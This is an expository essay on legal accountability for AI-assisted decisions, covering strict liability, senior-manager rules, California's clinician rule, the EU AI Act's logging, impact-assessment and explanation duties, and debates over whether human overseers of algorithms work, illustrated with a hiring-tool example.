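Strict liability for providers could also make deployers less careful. A hospital that expects the provider to pay for every missed tumour has less reason to give its doctors enough time. Lawmakers can limit this by letting the provider recover part of the money from a careless hospital, although that brings back some of the disputes about fault that strict liability was meant to avoid.

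The objection that liability discourages innovation is strongest for tools that do more good than harm. Suppose doctors working alone miss 50 of every 1,000 tumours, and doctors with the tool miss 16. If the provider had to pay £50,000 for every miss, it would owe £800,000, although its tool had prevented 34 others. A hospital without the tool would pay only for misses caused by its own negligence. That difference could delay a tool that saves lives. But if the hospital examines 100,000 scans to find those 1,000 tumours, the provider could cover the cost by charging £8 more per scan. Chang makes a related point about hiring, where recruiters and staffing agencies have faced liability as agents for decades and their industries have survived. A flaw in software that handles a billion applications, though, affects far more people than one agency's bad habits.

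That scale also makes insurance difficult. Insurers can cover many small, unconnected losses, but a fault in a popular tool could harm customers everywhere at once. Bauer describes insurance exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If providers can't buy cover, strict liability may drive out small companies and leave victims with claims against bankrupt ones. The European Parliament tried to address this in 2020 by proposing strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, compulsory insurance, and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not adopt the plan.

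The case for strict liability is fairly strong for physical injuries, since the provider knows most about its tool and can spread the cost over all its customers. It is weaker for hiring, where discrimination law already holds employers liable without proof of carelessness. Before bringing any of these claims, the applicant who scored 34 would have to find out that software produced the score and how it treated other people.

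## How do rules make sure that someone must explain a decision?

Some rules make a person or organisation answer for a decision even if nobody sues over it. They may name who has to answer, or require records that let an investigator reconstruct the decision. Public bodies must often also give reasons and face appeals.

### Senior managers in financial firms

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators struggled to discipline bank executives, who could blame committees and colleagues. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms, establishes in advance who is responsible. A regulator approves each senior manager, and a statement of responsibilities lists the parts of the business that the manager answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager personally,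 but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

A manager can be held responsible for a decision they did not make. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. When a supplier said it was ready, Abarca had relied on that assurance without making sure that TSB checked it properly. The personnel director in the hiring example similarly trusted the software company's tests, but the regime does not cover the director because a supermarket chain is not a financial firm.

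In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, as Alexander reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026). Members of a group that discusses AI with the Bank had already noted that it may become harder to keep a human in the loop as firms adopt AI agents, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

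Nobody can read every step an agent takes in handling thousands of loan applications, but one executive can decide whether the agent is fit to lend, who tests it and when to switch it off. The executive may know very little about any particular refusal, so the regime treats a failure to find out as a possible fault.

What counts as reasonable steps is less clear with AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, plans no AI-specific rules and expects firms to use existing frameworks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice (*AI in financial services*, 2026). The lawyer David Rundle complains that firms can learn little from them about what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). The Financial Stability Board has consulted on 12 "sound practices" for senior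 managers (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026).

Until regulators are more specific about what counts as reasonable steps, a bank might cite a human reviewer as proof that its executive took them. A rushed reviewer would then protect the executive, which is close to what the regime was meant to prevent. Regulators have also brought few cases against senior managers. Because these managers answer to regulators, a customer who is refused a loan cannot demand an explanation from them.

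### Doctors who must decide

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use software to review requests for treatment, but the software must not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances.

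Cigna's bulk denials show why the last requirement matters. A rule that only required a doctor's signature would have allowed them. California's wording requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, and a doctor who signs without opening the file has not done so.

But the law sets no minimum time for the review, so patients still depend on the doctor having enough time to disagree with the software. A regulator would have to inspect the insurer's records to find out whether the doctor read the file, because the denial letter looks the same either way. California had already reserved many such denials for clinicians long before 2025. The law mainly adds limits on what the software may do and gives regulators the power to inspect it.

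### Companies that answer for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach and removes the overseer. A car may count as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. An authorised company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, then answers for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. They keep other duties, such as insuring the car.

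Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. These powers suit software better than traffic fines do, because one correction can change how every car of that model behaves. The company doesn't simply take the driver's place in the criminal courts, but hiding safety information from regulators is a crime, and individuals at the company can be guilty of it too.

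The user could still become a moral crumple zone when the car issues a request to take over, because anyone who ignores the request loses their protection once the time allowed has passed. The Act therefore requires the request to be noticeable and to leave enough time to respond, and the car must cope safely if the user doesn't respond. In Tempe, the software detected the danger too late to give the user that time or to cope safely without them.

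The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez or George McGee, however, because both cars needed a human to watch the road. It does restrict advertising that could make drivers think such a car can drive itself. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. The driver remains responsible until then, and afterwards in every car without authorisation.

### Logs and impact assessments

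The person named to answer for a decision needs to be able to find out what happened. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for hiring tools, so the software company could plausibly argue that a log with the score, the time and the word "confirmed" is enough. Such a log would not show whether the recruiter opened the application.

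*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties into checks that an assessor can carry out. One check is whether the system records its actions and decisions in tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration. Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence, but a log that the chain could quietly edit after a complaint would be poor evidence. Technical standards may eventually settle such details, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update.

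Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe who could be harmed and how, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must then notify the regulator of the results.

Recording risks in advance makes it harder to claim ignorance later. If a bank wrote in March that its credit tool might disadvantage people with irregular incomes, its managers cannot say in September that nobody could have known. A bank that wrote nothing about an obvious risk has to explain the omission. In the Robodebt inquiry, the written legal warnings from early 2015 were important because they also made ignorance harder to claim.

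The supermarket chain does not have to do this assessment, because Article 27 covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The GDPR will still usually require ordinary private employers to assess the risks to people's data. The 2026 amendments to the Act (published on EUR-Lex) require the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire and an automated tool for the Article 27 assessment. These will save deployers money but also make it easier to fill in the answers without investigating anything.

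### The right to an explanation

People affected by a decision cannot see the logs, so Article 86 lets them ask the deployer for an explanation. This right covers most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it.

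Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision, so the chain can't avoid it by showing that a recruiter clicked "confirm", as it might try to do under the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. A proper account of the AI system's role should make clear whether the recruiter assessed the application or only accepted the score.

The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is uncertain. The 2026 amendments did not postpone the article, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but they did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the duties on providers and deployers. A deployer could therefore argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that the right does not apply to hiring tools before then.

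The CJEU has ruled on what an explanation under the GDPR must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer (CK in the ruling) a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She was refused even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that Dun & Bradstreet said its algorithm was a trade secret.

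Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company has to reveal about a score. The court addressed that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it.

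The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. In the hiring example, the chain might tell the applicant, "Without the two-year gap, your score would have been 57." This short explanation gives the applicant something to challenge. It does not show whether the tool treats women worse than men, because that requires comparing many applicants.

A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out the right to an explanation in every case that involves a trade secret. This compromise is sensible because someone outside the company checks whether the secrecy is justified. However, it is slow, and Mondaq expects it to add to regulators' work.

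### When the evidence is somewhere else

Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that owes an explanation often lacks the evidence to give one. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but they may not record the model's version, its settings, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds, or any later processing that changed the result.

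Suppose the applicant receives the score of 34 in April and asks for an explanation in November. The software company updated the tool in June, and the new version gives the same application a 47. The chain has deleted its April logs, as the six-month minimum allows. It can explain how the tool works now, but even an honest and helpful recruiter could not explain why the chain rejected the applicant.

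Article 25 is meant to pass evidence about an AI system to those who become responsible for it. When a deployer or another company takes over a provider's duties, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank applicants, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. Under the 2026 amendments, it must still supply its successor with technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, where these are relevant to meeting the Act's requirements.

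The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is large, because a chatbot company can easily add such a sentence to its terms of use. A personnel department that ignores it then has all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25 to the documents it needs to carry them out. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot used for hiring, but it leaves the applicant with a worse explanation.

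Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the other companies that supply its components to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The amendments added violations of these duties to the list of breaches that can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Articles 27 and 86 are not on that list, so penalties for breaching them depend largely on national law.

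Article 25 requires an agreement only between the provider and its suppliers, so the supermarket chain has to negotiate its own access. It could ask the software company to store each score with the version of the tool, the text as the tool read it and the factors that affected the score most. The chain's own system could record whether the recruiter opened the application and for how long. These records would make it much easier to expose a false claim of careful review, but they would also track the recruiters at work.

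### Reasons, discretion and appeals

Public bodies had to justify their decisions long before AI. English law imposes no general duty on them to give reasons, but many statutes do, and courts often require reasons as a matter of fairness. Someone who has lost a benefit needs to know why in order to challenge the decision, and being told only that a system gave them a low score would rarely be adequate.

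Courts also limit how far officials can give away their discretion. If a statute lets a council decide which families urgently need housing, the council generally cannot let a contractor decide instead, or apply a fixed rule and refuse to consider whether a family is an exception. An official who always follows a contractor's score may be doing both, even with full legal authority to depart from it.

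Parliament can explicitly permit automation. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. No one then has to pretend that an official considered each case, but making an official responsible does not by itself ensure that they understand the system.

A 2017 American ruling shows what can happen when a public body cannot explain a score. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with a statistical prediction. Low scores could cost teachers their jobs. SAS kept the program secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

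The teachers' union sued. A federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and let their due process claim go to trial. The constitutional right to due process requires fair procedures before the state takes away someone's job. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, because if a secret algorithm made fair procedures impossible, the remedy was for the district to stop using it for such decisions. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

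That remedy deals with the missing evidence more firmly than the AI Act does. A public body that cannot get an explanation from its supplier may have to give up the tool, so it has a strong reason to settle the matter before signing the contract. However, the Houston ruling was a preliminary one by a single trial court, and it depended on public school teachers' legal job protections.

Appeals put the decision before someone who had no part in it. A tribunal hearing a British benefits appeal can re-examine the facts and replace the decision. Judicial review is narrower, since the court usually checks only whether the decision was lawful and sends an unlawful one back. Either way, the person affected has to know they can challenge the decision and have the energy to do it. Officials may also lose many appeals without changing the policy, as happened with Robodebt.

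### Which rules reach whom

| Rule | Who has to answer, and to whom | Proof it creates | Does it need an attentive overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager rules | A named executive, to the regulator | A list of responsibilities and evidence of the steps taken | Only if the firm relies on one as a safeguard |
| California's clinician rule | The insurer, to the regulator, for a clinician's decision | A clinician's decision and the file behind it | Yes |
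| Automated Vehicles Act | An authorised company, to the regulator | Safety information from the company | No, except after a request to take over |
| AI Act Articles 12 and 27 | Providers and some deployers, to the regulator | Logs and a written assessment of risks | No, though both can show whether oversight was planned or took place |
| Article 86 and the GDPR | The organisation that made the decision, to the person affected | An explanation of that decision | No, but somebody has to ask for it |
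| Public law | A public body, to the person affected and a court or tribunal | Reasons and a record of the appeal | No, but somebody has to challenge the decision |

The rules also cover some people much better than others. From December 2027, if an Irish bank refused someone a loan based on a credit score from a high-risk AI system, that person could ask for an explanation under Article 86. The bank would need logs and an impact assessment, and a named executive could have to answer to the regulator, because Ireland has had senior manager rules similar to Britain's since 2024. The applicant who scored 34 would have the same right to an explanation at an Irish branch of the supermarket chain. But the chain would not have to write an impact assessment under Article 27, and no regulator would have a document naming the personnel director as answerable for the tool.

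## Should the law rely on human overseers at all?

Lawmakers still tend to require an attentive overseer, even though several of the rules that make someone explain a decision work without one. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a human in the loop as the default safeguard in new American policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to state legislation.

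### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway does harm. The promise of a human check makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who made the final decision.

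In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court held that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community (cited in Huq, 2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*). Judges could therefore keep using the scores as long as they made the decision themselves, even if they had no way to tell when a score was wrong.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad as a rule and works better as a default expectation. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, cites a study of a real workplace in which staff overruled many erroneous recommendations, and people also added something in the later Colorado child protection trial. But Walter agrees that oversight often fails. British police, for example, assumed that a facial recognition system was right three times as often as it was.

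The objection that human oversight gives false reassurance is harder to answer. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, argues that oversight remains a necessary safeguard but that the Act's version rests on problematic assumptions about human judgment and what overseers can know. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view in September 2026. According to Crick, it said the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and it wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view. Both positions are reasons to promise less from oversight and check it more, but not to remove the reviewer.

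Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) nearly reverse Green's argument about blame. They point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so naming a human overseer helps the law allocate liability, which compensates victims and gives somebody a reason to take care. But a company can also pay compensation and has a reason to avoid paying it, so the law doesn't need an overseer for either purpose. The EDPS agrees with Green on this point and warns organisations not to use a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

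### Making the agency prove its case

Green would keep oversight, although Walter reads the study as a proposal to abolish it. Green wants "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, a city council that wanted to buy the hiring tool would have to justify using a score in hiring at all. The justification would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the council can trust the tool. The council would also need evidence that its recruiters can catch the tool's errors, and would have to run experiments if there was none. In the second stage, the council would publish its case, and could adopt the tool only after democratic review and approval. Green would ban some uses outright.

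This reverses the burden of proof. Under most current policies, the council can assume its recruiters catch errors until a rejected applicant shows they didn't.

Such evidence is easier to produce for safety than for fairness. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, but people disagree about what a fair shortlist looks like, so a confidently worded report may obscure a contested choice about what counts as fair.

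Democratic review can also go wrong. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. Voters might also approve a harsh tool that affects only people on benefits. Green's proposal covers only government, so the supermarket chain could carry on as before.

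### Planning for bad overseers

An experiment might show that the council's recruiters can oversee the tool, but not that they still will in two years if the budget is tighter and they have become friends with the tool's supplier. Johann Laux therefore suggests designing oversight on the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent or badly motivated.

Laux calls this "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. People can trust a democracy partly because its elections, courts and divided powers don't depend on officials being good. Laux derives six principles, meant mainly for public bodies.

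| Principle | What the council might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Show that its overseers are competent |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Send doubtful cases to a panel |
| Limited competence of institutions | Divide oversight between bodies that check one another |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let applicants appeal, or sue if oversight fails |
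| Transparency | Publish how the oversight works and how well the overseers perform |

Some of these measures conflict. An auditor who knows the contract will end has less reason to please the supplier, but also leaves just after learning how the tool works. A panel can cancel out one member's mistake, but that member can also persuade the others to make it. Laux also thinks the AI Act's two-person check on biometric identification makes little sense as a way to pool judgment, because two people are too few, and that a third should be added if that is the purpose.

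Laux expects the principles to work better against bad motives than against incompetence. A panel of three recruiters with thirty seconds each would still miss most of what one alone would miss.

### Should oversight have to pass a test?

Walter wanted the AI Act to require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use, as part of the assessment a system must pass before sale. In its simplest form, the test would compare the results of supervised decisions with the results if the AI's output had been left unchanged. Legislators did not add this requirement, though the draft technical standard on oversight includes testing for automation bias.

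Where possible, the tests would also try out feedback. In an online experiment by Walter and two colleagues, explaining a biased algorithm helped more participants spot the bias but did not improve decisions on average. Telling participants how their past decisions had turned out improved both. Walter expects feedback to work mainly where the algorithm, the task and the people stay the same.

A convincing test would need many cases. Suppose the hiring tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 applications, and a recruiter corrects 20 of them but adds 10 new ones. Researchers would need about 2,350 applications whose right answers they already knew to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. At three minutes each, the recruiter would spend nearly 120 hours reading. A large software company can afford this, but the result would be weak evidence about recruiters who get thirty seconds per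 application, so the employer would have to repeat the test under its own conditions.

The proposals differ on what should happen when oversight fails. Walter would have the law limit or prohibit the oversight. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, which calls for randomised trials, would instead keep the system out of use in its current form if it shows biases that overseers can't prevent. In the earlier example, a recruiter raised the number of errors from 50 to 58.5. Walter's rule would remove the recruiter, leaving 50 errors. Under the other proposal, recruiters would decide without the tool and might make more errors or fewer. A test of oversight should therefore also measure how people do without the tool.

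### Can a contract show that the oversight is real?

Without a reliable test, a client needs some other way to tell real oversight from a sham. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer examines whether a contract could provide one. The formal model includes a provider that sells AI-assisted work backed by a human, a client, the courts, and insurers, whose cover affects how much the provider can pay.

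A client, like a regulator, can't see whether a provider's human reviewer catches mistakes. But a provider with a good reviewer can promise to pay a large sum if an error gets through. A provider with a sham reviewer would have to pay too often to make the same promise, so clients can use the promise to tell good reviewers from sham ones.

The promised sum has to be larger than the client's loss, because the client can't prove every failure. If an error costs £100,000 and the client can prove only half of such errors, the provider must promise £200,000 for the client to break even on average. In general, the promised sum must be at least 1/*θ* times the loss, where *θ* is the chance of proving the error. Bauer assumes that *θ* falls when the reviewer relies on the same underlying AI model as the system under review.

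But a court may refuse to enforce such a large promise. English courts reject a payment for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Bauer asks what would happen if they accepted the upkeep of real human oversight as a legitimate interest, and makes two important assumptions:

- A court that recognises this interest enforces the promise in full, which in the English version of the model means four times the loss. Otherwise it awards only the loss.
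- A court recognises the interest only if promises of this kind would actually separate good providers from bad ones, given what people currently expect courts to enforce.

This makes the law partly circular. Expectations determine whether the promises work, whether they work determines how courts rule, and the rulings shape the next round of expectations. If people expect courts to enforce *m* times the loss, the next expectation is:

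*m*′ = 1 + 3*F*(*m*)

Here *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which *m* is high enough for the promise to work. If people start by expecting courts to award twice the loss, the promise works in about 46 per cent of cases, so the next expectation is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38. Expectations then rise to about 3.1 and settle at 4. If people start at 1.6, the promise works in only about 8 per cent of cases, and expectations fall to 1.23 and then to 1, where courts award only the actual loss and no promise can show that oversight is real. The tipping point between these two outcomes is about 1.77.

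Bauer's main result concerns insurance. If insurers withdraw and providers can pay no more than 1.5 times the loss, promises to pay more are worthless, courts see no interest to protect, and expectations start to fall. In Bauer's example, a one-period withdrawal does no lasting harm, but after three periods expectations have dropped below the tipping point and keep falling even when insurance returns.

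This result depends mostly on the assumption about when courts recognise the interest, and Bauer knows of no decided case that supports it. It also depends on all-or-nothing enforcement. If courts enforced a recognised promise only at the expected multiple, the tipping point would disappear, and expectations would sink to 1 from anywhere in the range where cases differ. Bauer took the fourfold figure from English litigation over default interest, and under other plausible settings the tipping point lies between about 1.6 and 2.2. Bauer also proved the core of the tipping argument in Lean, a proof-checking language, which shows that the logic is sound but not how judges will behave.

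Providers may also be able to avoid the problem. The English rule covers only payments for breach, so a contract could cut the price instead when an error gets through. Planted errors could give clients direct evidence about a reviewer, which would make the promise less important. But the model concerns what a client can enforce, and the applicant who scored 34 has no contract with the software company and would receive none of the money.

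### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if a recruiter did not improve the results, there might be other reasons to keep one. Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision by the state: overall accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned judgment, and wider effects on society. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and that people would do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would cover fair procedure, privacy and equality and be enforceable in court. Huq also points out that people take part in every machine decision by designing the machine, so the argument is about when a human takes part.

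Many people feel that an organisation that reduces them to a score has not treated them as a person, so dignity seems to require a human in every case. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that relying on what can be counted changes the decision. But they also find that people often review algorithmic output badly. Their argument therefore supports having people make the decision more than having them check a score. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" without reading has not treated the applicant with respect, and an employer that calls this a human decision has also misled the applicant.

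Being heard requires less. The applicant with the career gap wants to explain to somebody that a parent needed care, and to get an answer. A form could collect the explanation, but the tool could take it into account only if its designers had anticipated that kind of case. An appeal is enough if it comes while there are still interviews to offer. When someone could lose their home or liberty, the hearing should come before the decision takes effect. People who have nothing to add don't need a hearing.

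Mercy is for cases that a sensible rule handles badly, and it requires a person with discretion. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who finds out that a struggling pupil is caring for siblings, and extends the deadlines. But discretion can also make decisions harsher. Walter cites a Human Rights Watch report that American judges commonly overruled algorithms in ways that harmed defendants. An organisation can limit this risk by letting reviewers change decisions only in the affected person's favour. It doesn't need to review every case, but appeals alone may not be enough, because such a pupil may have no time to appeal. Teachers, caseworkers and relatives should be able to refer a case too.

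The strongest reason for relying on human overseers is contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get it changed. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Crick adds that people need to know that AI played a part, understand enough to object, and have somewhere effective to take the objection.

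Contestability means that people can have a decision reviewed on appeal, and they still need that appeal when a human reviews every case. *Conceptualising Contestability (2021)*, which analyses submissions to an Australian consultation on AI, quotes the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller. They argue that the right to human review should apply even if a human made the final decision with AI's help. Their argument makes sense because the applicant wouldn't want the recruiter who confirmed the score of 34 to hear the appeal.

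Legitimacy depends on whether people accept an institution's right to decide. Many people would currently rather have a human decide, but *A Right to a Better Decision*, in *The Regulatory Review*, suggests that they may come to demand AI as they get used to it. A preference that may change is a weak basis for a permanent right to a human decision. It is still a good reason to ask the public before a government automates a decision, as Green proposes, and the government can do that without having an official read every file.

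### Three regimes compared

Suppose the hiring tool processes 1,000 applications and wrongly rejects 50 suitable people. The law could require a reviewer for every case. It could allow full automation if the company is strictly liable for wrongful rejections and a human hears appeals. Or it could ban the tool. The figures below are invented, except those for the recruiter from the earlier example, who catches 40 per cent of errors and overturns 3 per cent of correct outputs.

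Under automation, assume that 100 people appeal, including 15 of the 50 whom the tool wrongly rejected. Spending 15 minutes on each appeal, the reviewer corrects 12 of those 15 rejections and mistakenly accepts about four of the other 85 people. Under a ban, assume that recruiters spend five minutes on each application and get 8 per cent wrong.

| | Reviewer for every case | Automation, strict liability and appeal | Ban |
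|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left | 58.5 | About 42 | 80 |
| Staff time | 50 hours | 25 hours, plus compensation | 83 hours |
| Redress | Uncertain, as the employer can say that a person has already decided | Appeal and compensation for those who claim | Ordinary complaints and discrimination claims |
| Who answers | The employer, which can point to the reviewer | The company that the law makes liable | The employer, through the person who decided |

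Automation does best here, but 35 of the people the tool wrongly rejected never appeal. The result also depends on who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines a grading system in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against low grades that were correct, and fallible reviewers give in to some of them. If only two of the 100 appellants had been wrongly rejected, and the reviewer accepted both of them and ten of the others, errors would rise from 50 to 58. The essay therefore argues for reviewing the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases. For example, if three people with career gaps win their appeals, the chain should check everyone else with a career gap.

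Strict liability is also less effective for small losses. An applicant who misses an interview that offered a one-in-ten chance of a shop job might lose the equivalent of a few hundred pounds, which is too little to sue over. The company would pay for such losses only if a regulator claimed on behalf of everyone affected or imposed a penalty. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already allows most automated decisions as long as people can challenge them, but it did not add strict liability.

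For frequent decisions whose results can be measured and reversed, automation with appeal and liability looks better than compulsory review, provided the company tells people about their rights. Reviewing every case makes more sense when a mistake can't be undone, or when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, as the Colorado teams did. Even then, the organisation should have to show that the review helps.

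A ban is right where the machine has nothing sound to predict. Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve ethical judgment, or where no measurable quantity tracks what matters. For instance, if nothing measurable tracks how well people do a job, employers should stop using machines to evaluate them. The hiring tool may fail this test. Its engineers trained it on the company's past hires, which show whom managers chose but not how well the rejected applicants would have worked. Unless the software company can show that a low score predicts poor work, the chain shouldn't use the score, even if a recruiter confirms it.
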